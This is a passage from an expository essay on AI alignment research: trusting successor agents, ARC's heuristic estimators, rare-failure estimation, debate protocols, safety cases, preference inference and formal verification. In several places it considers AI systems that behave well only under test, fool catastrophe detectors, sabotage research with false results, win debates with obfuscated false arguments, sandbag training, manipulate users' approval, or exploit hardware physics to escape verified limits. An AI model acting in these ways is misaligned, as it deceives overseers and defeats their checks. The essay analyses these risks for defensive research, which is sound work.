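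Accurate beliefs are therefore not enough for self-trust. The post conjectures that agents solve this problem by adopting an identity, a simple picture of themselves that each player expects the others to respect. A recovering alcoholic may stay sober because drinking would contradict who she now is, without calculating how one drink would affect her later choices. This is plausible for people but has not yet been proved as a theorem. An identity can also preserve a bad pattern, as when Dean's belief that he is hard-working helps keep him up late.

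### Learning whom to trust

An agent might come to trust its later choices through experience. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unreviewed draft from 2026, tries to weaken Theorem 3 in this way. It lets the agent misjudge the value of its future choice by some amount ε, and shows that the agent then prefers a modification by at most ε. It also argues that an agent that repeatedly faces the same decisions, with stable average rewards, can learn the values well enough for its average error to approach zero.

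The average error can approach zero while large errors continue forever. Suppose the agent makes an error of 1 point on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and none on the others. Over the first million rounds, it makes a thousand errors, and the average is 0.001. The agent might prefer to modify itself on any of those thousand rounds, and one irreversible modification could be enough to ruin its goal.

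The draft also requires either that the agent's decisions fit together in a convenient way or that the agent commit to trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely. The second option doesn't require trying any irreversible modifications, because fairness lets the agent learn their value from equivalent ordinary actions. But at the dam, it would mean opening all the gates during a flood from time to time. The draft keeps the limit of one changed response per modification and leaves open what happens if the successor has a separate system of beliefs.

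Demski has since turned to a version of that problem. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, says on its page *Abram Demski* that he has put aside the search for a perfect decision theory to model something closer to what happens in AI companies. He uses one logical inductor to represent the progress of human science and philosophy and another to represent the progress of AI, and studies when the first should trust the second. Both update on new information in the usual way.

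A track record could provide some of this trust. If traders in the human market can see the AI's prices, and those prices are more accurate than the human ones on questions that are later settled, a trader who copies them will profit until the human prices catch up. But this works only for claims that are eventually settled, and only if people can survive the early mistakes. A claim that a new successor will stay friendly for a thousand years will not be settled in time, and the first failure may leave no one alive to learn from it.

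## Reasons weaker than proof: heuristic arguments and interactive proofs

People often have good reasons to believe claims that they can't prove or settle from a track record. Two research programmes try to make such reasons precise by studying what a checker with limited time could verify. In work on heuristic arguments, the checker uses an argument that falls short of proof to produce an estimate. In work on interactive proofs, the checker can question a far more capable reasoner that it does not trust.

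### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians believe that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, like 11 and 13, but nobody has proved it. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) use these twin primes to illustrate the kind of reasoning they want to make exact. The paper is from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on making AI systems do what people intend.

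A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, this is about 1 in 14. It is extremely hard to calculate how often x and x + 2 are both prime. The presumption of independence says to multiply the two probabilities unless someone has noticed a connection between the events, which gives 1/(ln x)² for the pair. Adding this up for every x below a million gives about 6,250 pairs. Christiano and colleagues use a quicker formula, N/(ln N)², where N is one million. It gives only about 5,240 because it assigns every number below N the same probability of being prime as N.

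However, the chance that x + 2 is prime depends on whether x is prime. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. If the two numbers were independent, neither would be divisible by 3 in 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 of cases. This happens in only 1/3 of cases, when x leaves a remainder of 2, so the estimate should be multiplied by 3/4. The same calculation gives 15/16 for divisibility by 5, and all the primes together give a factor of about 1.32. This raises the estimate to about 8,250 pairs, about 1 per cent above the true number of 8,169.

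The same method can fail completely. For x and x + 1, it also first estimates about 6,250 pairs of primes, but one of any two neighbours is even, so the only pair is 2 and 3. It fails more subtly for the equation a³ + b³ = c³. Presuming independence gives a probability of 1 that the equation has a solution in positive whole numbers, with about three solutions expected below a million. A search finds none, which would happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time. The presumption fails because the possible solutions are connected. Every large solution would have to come from a smaller one, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all.

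The probability of 1 was therefore wrong, even though each step was reasonable given what the reasoner had noticed. Christiano and colleagues explain that such a figure measures only uncertainty due to chance, not the possibility that someone will find a new connection.

### An estimator that weighs arguments

A proof checker either accepts a proof or disproof of a statement, or remains undecided. Christiano and colleagues propose a heuristic estimator, which takes a quantity X and any number of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and always produces a best guess, written Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ). It has to accept several arguments because a later one may overturn an earlier one. They want it to have six properties:

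- The estimate for a constant is that constant.
- The estimate for aX + bY is a times the estimate for X plus b times the estimate for Y.
- If someone can prove that X is at least 0, there is an argument that keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate for XY is the product of their estimates.

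The fourth and sixth properties are informal, since they depend on what counts as relevant. Christiano and colleagues know of no estimator that has all six. A logical inductor, the market in mathematical claims, could learn from experience to rely on heuristic arguments, but it would not identify a good one when first given it.

An example from the paper shows the difficulty with a small circuit that takes three random bits. Its last gate gives 1 when exactly one of two earlier gates does. If every gate's inputs were independent, each of the earlier gates would give 1 with probability 3/8, and the circuit would give 1 with probability 30/64, or about 47 per cent. The true probability is 25 per cent, because the two earlier gates share an input. A better estimator could track some correlations and ignore the rest. The best one Christiano and colleagues found does this, but it sometimes gives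 probabilities outside the range from 0 to 1.

They also suggest, in a passage they call speculative, that a heuristic estimator might be able to trust itself where a formal system can't. Suppose an argument shows only that there is another argument that X is large. An estimator that trusts itself would raise its estimate of X without seeing the other argument. The parent at the dam needed a similar step, from "my successor has proved that this setting is safe" to "this setting is safe". The estimator can take this step provisionally, without giving a high probability to the general claim that whatever it has an argument for is true, so Löb's theorem does not seem to apply.

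Christiano and colleagues apply this to the standard axioms of set theory. Set theory can prove each finite collection of its axioms consistent, and can also prove that such a proof always exists. It cannot prove that all the axioms together are consistent, unless they are inconsistent. Artemov's series of consistency proofs had the same gap. A self-trusting estimator could conclude that the axioms are almost certainly consistent, and withdraw this conclusion if anyone found a contradiction.

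An agent should be cautious about using this rule to trust a successor, because false claims can also have persuasive arguments. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and an estimator with no information about them estimates their sum as 0. If A is 1 and B and C are −1, the sum is −1. A valid proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1, further from the truth. Christiano and colleagues expect that anyone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find some. A successor seeking approval could give its parent only the facts in its favor, so the parent would also need to know how the successor had chosen its arguments.

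### Outrageous coincidences

A heuristic estimator is useful only if there are arguments for it to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, even if they could not prove it. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns a version of this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits.

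The circuits are reversible, meaning that every gate can be run backwards. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns strings of 3n bits into strings of 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. According to the conjecture, there is an algorithm V that runs in polynomial time, takes C and a string of advice π, and meets two conditions:

- For every C that has the property P(C), there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C such that V(C, π) = 1.
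- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each would have a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. The probability that none of them does would be about e^(−2ⁿ), or about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10. Yet a circuit that flips every bit has this property, because it turns the final zeros into ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some structure, as this one does, that can be described in short advice.

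The verifier may also accept some circuits that lack the property. If it had to reject all of them, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. NP = coNP would mean, for example, that every logical formula with no solution has a short proof that it has none.

ARC explains why V cannot avoid wrongly accepting some circuits. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest. Only 2ⁿ cases then matter, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of breaking the property, so the property holds with probability about 1/e, or 37 per cent. Nothing else distinguishes circuits with the property from those without it. Since V has to accept every circuit with the property, it will probably accept many without it. Its acceptance therefore shows that the property is plausible, which falls far short of showing that a successor is safe.

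ARC cares about the conjecture because a trained neural network is also surprising. It predicts its training data far better than a network whose weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, are random. If every such surprise has an explanation, an algorithm might use it to predict what the network will do in new situations. The explanation could be as large as the network, and no person would have to understand it. If the conjecture turned out to be false, ARC might lose confidence that networks are explainable in this sense and change direction.

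Nobody has proved or refuted the computational no-coincidence conjecture, and ARC suspects that if it is true, the standard axioms of set theory cannot prove it. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, given a further plausible assumption, a slightly weakened version implies arbitrarily stronger ones. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose applying the conjecture to neural networks instead of circuits. They show that wide random networks have nearly independent outputs exactly when each unit applies a nonlinear function whose average over normally distributed inputs is zero. This would help researchers judge what to expect from a network by chance, and therefore what needs explaining.

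### Estimating rare failures

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since adopted a more concrete goal. *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes builders who have a detector, a program that labels each output of an AI as catastrophic or not. They want to know how often the AI will set it off, so that they can train the AI to do so less. They could run the AI on random inputs and count, but measuring a failure that happens once in 10¹⁸ inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs. But suppose the structure of the AI and the detector shows that the detector goes off only if three independent conditions all hold. If each holds once in a million inputs, about a million runs per condition are enough to estimate the product of their probabilities, 10⁻¹⁸.

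ARC's matching sampling principle generalises this. Under this principle, every type of network has an estimator that uses the network's weights and a short explanation of its structure. The estimator takes no longer than running the network on a given number of random inputs, and on average it is at least as accurate as that sampling. The estimator must answer a randomly chosen question about the network, so that the explanation can't just state the answer.

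The estimator must also be mechanistic, a term that ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must never assume that the cases it has not examined resemble those it has. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that someone tries. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no other explanation for these outputs would estimate 100/2ⁿ, where n is the number of input bits, because it would still assume an average of 0 on the untested inputs. This makes sense for an AI that might behave well only when it recognises a test, though it looks perverse for an ordinary program.

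ARC reported in 2025 that it could match sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating the size of a region bounded by random planes. The clearest result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP is a simple neural network in which each layer feeds the next. The paper's algorithm calculates the approximate distribution of values at each layer from the distribution at the layer before, instead of running inputs through the network. It tracks the means and correlations and, for more accuracy, can also track quantities that measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one.

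For a network with n units in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε² if the number of layers is fixed, the units apply polynomials and ε is at most about 1/n. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithms beat sampling across budgets spanning a factor of ten million, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The advantage grew as the event became rarer. ARC has since launched a contest with AIcrowd to improve on these algorithms.

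All these networks had random weights. A trained network has structure, and the estimator would need an explanation of it. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) says that the organisation does not fully understand any non-trivial example of finding and using such structure. Disguised structure may also be impossible to find in a finished network, so ARC hopes to record structure as training creates it. *Returning to ARC* (2026), by the organisation's executive director, rates it very likely that good explanations exist, but puts the chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network below 50 per cent. It gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

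If the programme succeeded, an agent could estimate how often a successor would set off a given detector on a given range of inputs. This would help an agent that has to preserve its goal through a billion modifications, because mechanistic methods could in principle estimate failure rates too low to measure by testing.

But unnoticed connections matter more as the estimate gets smaller. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the explanation missed something that makes the detector's three conditions always occur together. If so, the detector would go off with probability one in a million, which contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ to the overall risk. This is a billion times the original estimate, and too high for a goal that has to survive a billion modifications.

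The detector is also a problem, as the judge in a filter was, because nobody has written a program that can recognise friendliness. ARC acknowledges that a more intelligent successor might fool a detector built from today's AI systems. ARC's plan needs a mathematically defined function, however slow to compute, that scores an AI's outputs or their effects on the world, but ARC has spent very little time looking for one. If the function defined a good outcome only as one that the user will later approve of, it could not distinguish an AI that got this approval by improving the world from one that got it by influencing the user's judgement.

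### Checking a stronger prover

Heuristic arguments weaken the claim to make it easier to support. Interactive proofs keep nearly all the certainty of a proof, but replace the written text with a conversation. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced them in the 1980s. A verifier with limited time questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and may give false answers. The verifier chooses some of its questions at random, so the prover cannot prepare for them.

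Suppose the prover claims to know how many ways there are to make the formula "x or y" true, where x and y can each be 0 or 1. The expression g(x, y) = x + y − xy equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so the answer is the sum of g over all four combinations. The verifier can check it as follows:

1. The prover claims that the sum is 3.
2. The verifier asks for the sum over y alone, with x left open. The prover sends h(x) = x + 1. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 1 + 2 = 3.
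3. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 7. The prover now has to defend h(7) = 8.
4. The verifier asks for g(7, y), with y left open. The prover sends 7 − 6y. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 7 + 1 = 8.
5. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 5. The prover's expression gives 7 − 30 = −23. The verifier calculates g(7, 5) = 7 + 5 − 35 = −23 for itself and accepts.

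If the prover claimed that the sum was 4, it would have to send a false expression in the second step, such as 2x + 1. Two different straight lines meet at most once, and this expression's line meets the true one's at x = 0. At any other x, the prover would have to defend another false value, and the verifier would almost certainly catch it in the last step. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ combinations, but the conversation takes only 100 rounds. Longer formulas give curves instead of lines, but these also meet at only a few points.

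This method led to the theorem IP = PSPACE, which Adi Shamir proved in 1990. IP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of every true "yes" but has almost no chance of convincing it of a false one. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem states that these are the same problems, which include deciding which player can force a win in many board games of limited length. A person with a laptop could therefore check a machine's claim that White can force a win in such a game, even if nobody could work out how White should play.

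This is close to what the Vingean principle requires, because the verifier does not have to predict or trust the prover. But the claim has to be about a precisely defined computation. Christiano and colleagues also point out that these systems often need extraordinarily powerful provers. In the example with 100 variables, even an honest prover might have to add up all 10³⁰ combinations.

### Debate between AI systems

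In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a related method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Suppose one debater states how many combinations of variable values make a formula true. It then states how many of these set the variable x to 0 and how many set it to 1. If the original total is wrong, at least one of these figures is wrong, and the opponent chooses which to dispute. They repeat this with the other variables until they disagree about a single combination, which the judge can check. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with polynomial time can in theory settle any problem in PSPACE.

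However, the opponent might have to count all the combinations itself to choose the right figure to dispute. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate to avoid this. They assume that the right answer can be reached by a procedure with a manageable number of steps, some of which may require human judgement. One debater writes down the result of every step, the other points to a step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

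For example, people could review a successor's code by asking the same question about each of 10,000 functions. They would not have time for all 10,000, but two AI systems that can predict the answers could debate the result, and a person would answer only a few questions. The honest debater needs little more time than the full procedure would take, even if its opponent has exponentially more time. The protocol allows for variation in human judgement as long as small changes in the probabilities of people's answers have only a limited effect on the final result.

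The guarantee depends on having the procedure. For a harder question, the debaters may have to decide for themselves how to break it down. A dishonest debater can then, as Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020, give an obfuscated argument, which contains a mistake but has so many steps that neither debater can find it.

Suppose a 600-digit number N ends in 1 and is the product of two secret primes of equal length. A debater claims that neither prime ends in 7. To support this, it divides the possible primes into a million ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of N ending in 7. Since the product of the primes ends in 1, their last digits must be 1 and 1, 9 and 9, or 3 and 7 in either order. These four cases are about equally likely, so the claim is false about half the time, and then exactly one range contains the prime ending in 7. No known method would let the opponent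 find that range in a reasonable time. If the judge accepts the argument because nobody has found a mistake, a dishonest debater wins with a false claim about half the time. If the judge rejects every argument like this, honest debaters sometimes lose even though their claims are true.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a partial solution called prover-estimator debate. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each of them a probability. The prover then picks one smaller claim and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. In the example, the estimator can give each range a probability of half a millionth that it contains the factor. The prover can't improve on this because it can't find the factors either. The original claim therefore keeps a probability of about one half, and the estimator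 never has to find the mistake.

Under certain conditions, an honest debater can now win with about as much computation as its opponent. The main condition is stability: small errors in the probabilities must not change the conclusion much. The argument about N is unstable, because if the estimator gave each range a chance of one millionth instead of half a millionth, the claim's probability would fall from one half to zero. Honest provers therefore also need to find stable arguments for their claims. Long chains of reasoning in which every step has to be correct are often unstable, and there may be no stable argument that a successor will keep its goals through a billion changes.

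### From debate to an honest successor

Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving published a sketch in 2025 of how debate could support a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate to be honest. The argument has four main claims:

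| Claim | What could make it false |
|---|---|
| The agent has become good at debate | It deliberately avoids trying better strategies during training, so training never rewards them |
| Being good at debate makes it mostly honest | Obfuscated arguments win, or the human judges make systematic mistakes |
| It will not become much less honest in use | New tasks change its behavior faster than continued training can correct it |
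| The setting can tolerate some errors | One false answer is enough to cause a disaster |

Buhl and her co-authors present this as a research plan and identify problems that researchers would have to solve before it could justify using a real system. The first claim concerns training as well as the rules of debate, and a theorem can show that honesty is the best strategy without showing that training will find it.

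An agent that designs its own successor is the kind of researcher the sketch describes. If the argument worked, people could rely on most of what the agent told them about its designs. If it answered 10,000 technical questions and 1 per cent of the answers were false, other experiments might reveal many of the 100 mistakes before they did serious harm. The argument is much less reassuring if one of the questions is whether to hand over control to the successor, because a wrong answer to that question might be impossible to correct.

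Debate allows human judgement to be part of the computation, so nobody has to write a program that recognises good outcomes. But the debaters still need to turn a claim about a successor's goals into questions people can answer, such as what the successor would do in various situations and whether people would approve. Two successors with different goals might act the same way in every situation anyone thinks to describe, and in the situations that matter most, people may not know whether an action is good for them. The debaters might then have to argue about what people would think after much longer reflection. Nobody has specified how that reflection should go, so there is no agreed procedure whose steps a judge could check. An honest agent could report its best guess about what its successor would want, but that guess might be wrong.

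## From a theorem about a model to a claim about the world

A proof shows that a formal statement follows from its assumptions. For example, the hospital pump described earlier provably never delivers more than 5 millilitres in an hour. To conclude that it won't poison the patient, the hospital also has to know that 5 millilitres is a safe dose, that the patient will react to the drug in the usual way, and that the motor pushes out the amount the program specifies.

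A proof of friendliness would leave the same gaps on a much larger scale. Even with better logic, someone would have to define "friendly", describe the world in which the AI acts, and check that the machine runs the program in the proof.

### A definition that avoids listing what is good

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, defines a goal without listing good outcomes. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was, so Fred's volition is box B.

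The AI would work out what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". It would act only where these wishes agreed strongly enough. A strong and clear preference of 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60 per cent, so this is not a majority vote. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory, a young AI would call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

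This definition is attractive because it allows people to have a volition about things they do not understand. Fred may never have heard of a solar system, but he would not want an AI to fill one with paperclips.

A proof, however, needs an exact statement. Yudkowsky describes the procedure for working out a volition only as "something complicated", and warns that naming a program after the procedure does not make the program carry it out. The same name could be given to a program that imagines Fred as a potted plant and interprets the waving of his leaves. The rule for weighing preferences is also undecided. If a strong preference counts 8 times as much as a weak one, the 10 per cent with a strong preference outweigh the 60 per cent with a weak one by 80 to 60. If it counts 5 times as much, they lose by 50 to 60. Someone could prove that an AI follows either rule, but the proof would not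 show which rule is right.

A superintelligent AI would probably know what we meant, but it would act on this knowledge only if it already had the goal of doing what we meant. Its programmers would have to give it that goal before it was intelligent enough to help them define it.

### One set of choices, two opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even perfect knowledge of people's behavior is not enough for an AI to learn the goal.

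In the model, a person follows a policy π, which covers every situation. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy and represents all the person's skill, mistakes and biases. The AI is given π and searches for a planner and a reward function that fit it, meaning that p(R) = π.

Suppose that Ines makes three choices:

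| What Ines does | What she could have done | Scores by R | Scores by −R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes her medicine | Skip it | 0.8 against −0.5 | −0.8 against 0.5 |
| Walks to work | Drive | 0.3 against 0.1 | −0.3 against −0.1 |
| Visits a friend | Stay at home | 0.6 against −0.2 | −0.6 against 0.2 |

One explanation is that Ines has the goal R and always chooses the option that scores higher on R. Another is that she has the opposite goal, −R, and always chooses the option that scores lower on −R. Both explanations predict all her choices. An AI that accepted the first would remind her to take her medicine, and one that accepted the second would hide it.

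The second explanation seems absurd because it makes Ines wrong about everything, but Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, gives almost no reason to reject it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation. A programmer could turn the first explanation into the second by changing the sign of the scores and replacing "higher" with "lower", which adds almost no length. The same change works for every planner. Define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of any reward function and then does what p would do. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so whenever R fits the behavior, −R fits it too.

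Some explanations are probably simpler than the sensible one. Perhaps Ines wants nothing and just has these habits, or perhaps her only goal is to do exactly what she does. Any explanation that predicts her policy has to contain the information in the policy, and these two add hardly anything to it. A sensible explanation also has to specify which of her choices are mistakes. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that treats this as a bias has to account for that difference.

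The result about opposite goals is a theorem, provided that the programming language can express a change of sign briefly. The claim that sensible explanations are longer is only a conjecture, because nobody has defined "sensible". But the theorem alone shows that we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite.

Fred's choice is ambiguous in the same way. He may want the diamond and think it is in box A, or he may want an empty box and know that box A is empty. If he looks disappointed when he opens the box, that supports the first explanation only if we assume that people look disappointed when they don't get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and argue that people must share many of them, since people often agree about what others want. The designers of an AI would have to choose which normative assumptions to build in, and observation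 alone could not show that they had chosen well.

The AI might do better by examining how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which would lose only if Bob held one unlikely pair of cards, and she decides to call. Suppose she will win or lose $100 by calling, and folding would cost her nothing. She may want money and judge from the cards that she has a 95 per cent chance of winning, which makes calling worth $90 on average. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that she has only a 20 per cent chance of winning. She would then expect to lose $60 on average, which is consistent with what she wants.

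If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to find out which estimate she used. This would work only if the part labelled "chance of winning" really represented her chance of winning, and the parts of a human brain have no labels.

An AI could also misuse a correct explanation of someone's behaviour. Suppose it works out that Ines wants to be healthy but forgets her medicine one day in ten. By her own reward function, she would be better off if the AI controlled what she did. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot that only maximised an irrational person's reward would take control away from that person, and they acknowledge that their model does not yet include self-determination. A definition of "friendly" would therefore also have to specify when people should make their own decisions.

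### World model, specification and verifier

Designers could instead write down a more limited goal and state all their assumptions about the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose doing this with three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what the designers are unsure about.
- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
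- A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

One of their examples is an AI that screens orders for DNA. The specification requires it to reject sequences that someone could use to make pathogens or poisons, and the world model relates molecular structure to disease. The verifier can check the AI's outputs one at a time, so nobody has to understand how the AI produces them.

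A guaranteed safe AI need not be Friendly. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale that ends with a complete description of everything people might want in every context, but a DNA screener needs a much less complete specification. Their definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the world model to cover all future effects that matter for safety. For an AI that builds successors, these include the effects of its successors, so verifying the AI would raise the problem of trusting an agent that nobody can predict.

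The world model may also be wrong, and small chances of error build up over time, as they do over repeated self-modifications. If the chance of an error is 1 in 1,000 each day, a safety proof that covers a week has about a 99.3 per cent chance of holding in the real world, but one that covers a year has only about a 69 per cent chance. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running an AI for a limited period and then verifying it again. This makes each proof easier, but the chance that 52 weekly proofs all hold is still only about 69 per cent unless the designers use what they observe to improve the model.

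People are especially hard to model. The world model can list a set of things a person might do instead of predicting which one they will do, and the verifier then has to show that the AI is safe whichever they choose. The proof may miss the dangerous case if the set is too small, but a set that is too large may lead the verifier to reject every useful plan.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that this approach will soon give strong guarantees about the physical world. In his first example, engineers formally checked the design of a computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021, but this did not prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software, so perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from about 50 to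 40 per cent.

His second example is biology. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an exceptionally simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and Dickson thinks that precisely predicting the effect of a new virus would require simulating a whole body for years. The simulation would also need detailed measurements of the body at the start. Mapping just one millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, similarly compares the biology required to "a thousand years of progress".

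Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex, and gave three replies:

1. The world model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee weaker but still honest.
2. An AI that can reliably carry out a complicated plan to harm humanity must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible.
3. Every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

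The third reply is right, but it does not show that the guarantee will be strong. The second is weaker than it looks, because an AI might understand the world well enough to make one plan succeed, while its designers would have to exclude every harmful plan. They would be like a guard who has to know about every unlocked window when a burglar needs to know about only one. The AI's knowledge might also be in a form people could not check.

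Dickson overlooks a less demanding kind of guarantee in the biological argument. A DNA machine that makes only sequences from an approved list does not need a model of the human body, as long as the list is safe, but it can't make a new medicine until someone adds it to the list. Proponents of formal verification often defend limited guarantees like this one, but these may miss indirect harm. A programmer who supports formal verification pointed out that a program can meet its specification and still crash someone else's database, if a harmless-looking series of requests triggers an unknown bug. To exclude this, the specification would have to describe every other system that the program might affect.

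The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas, initially directed by Dalrymple. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, one aim was to build a language and platform where people could maintain world models and specifications and check proofs. Another part of the programme was to develop the machine learning for this work, and DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists an £18 million call for a team to lead it. ARIA (2025) explained that November that it had stopped the selection before choosing a team because frontier AI was improving so fast that many of the capabilities would probably arrive without a dedicated team.

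Nora Ammann now directs the programme. ARIA announced in 2026 that it was moving towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. It is also spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. These are sensible places to start because engineers can describe a chip much more precisely than anyone can describe a human body. The change of direction does not answer Dickson's objections about biology and human behavior.

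Dalrymple has also become less hopeful about guarantees for advanced AI. In an interview reported in Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, he said the science needed to make such systems reliable would probably not arrive in time, given the economic pressure. He recommended controlling the systems and limiting the damage they could do.

### The program and the machine

Even for software, a proof covers only a model of the machine. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system core that controls how other programs use memory and devices. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code never do anything that a formal specification forbids. Others later proved that, in a correctly configured system, one program can't change another's data without permission.

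The first proof assumed that the compiler, which translates C into processor instructions, made no mistakes. It also assumed that the startup code and a few hundred lines of hand-written machine instructions were correct. Researchers have since removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors by proving that the translated instructions match the C code. But they still have to assume that the processor and memory work as their manuals describe.

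Attackers can exploit this assumption. In some memory chips, a program that rapidly accesses one row of cells many thousands of times can change bits in the next row. This effect, known as Rowhammer, lets a program change data it has no permission to write to. The theorem about permissions is still true of the model, in which a bit stays the same until some program writes to it, but it doesn't hold for the chip. As Dalrymple and colleagues note, people have hacked formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware.

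An AI that searches widely for effective plans would be more likely than an ordinary program to violate such assumptions. If a physical effect outside the model would help it achieve its goal, it might find that effect even if its designers never had.

One remedy is to verify the hardware too. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a proposal to build systems from simple parts, such as sensors and memory devices, each with a proof based on physics that it meets its specification. Each part would reveal any tampering and could erase the secret keys it held. A factory would still have to build each part as designed. Dickson points out that a buyer with a correct proof about a machine also has to know that the machine on the table is the one in the proof, with no faults or hidden changes. Someone using an AI over the internet is worse off, because they cannot see what program is answering them. Dickson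 concludes that guarantees about physical systems would require intensive and continuous inspections.

### When AI systems write the proofs

Formal verification has been slow and expensive. The first seL4 proof took skilled people about 20 years of combined work, for a program that would fit in a short book. AI systems may now change this. With *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in the formal language Lean, which readers can check without trusting the model. Readers have more reason to be cautious about the other manuscripts, which OpenAI acknowledged could contain errors (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026).

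These manuscripts make it less plausible that a shortage of people who can write proofs will remain the main obstacle to verifying large computer systems, though they do not show that the same model could verify one. Automated proof writing would also let agents that accept only changes with a proof consider many more changes.

But someone still has to decide what to prove. Suppose a programmer asks an AI for a program that sorts lists, along with a proof that its output is always in increasing order. The AI could supply a program that always returns an empty list, and the proof would be correct. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. This mistake is easy to correct because everyone knows what sorting is. *Provably Safe AI*, another talk on FAR.AI's website, gives an example in which the task is also well understood. An automated method extracted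 Python code from a neural network that had learned to add, and the researchers then proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly.

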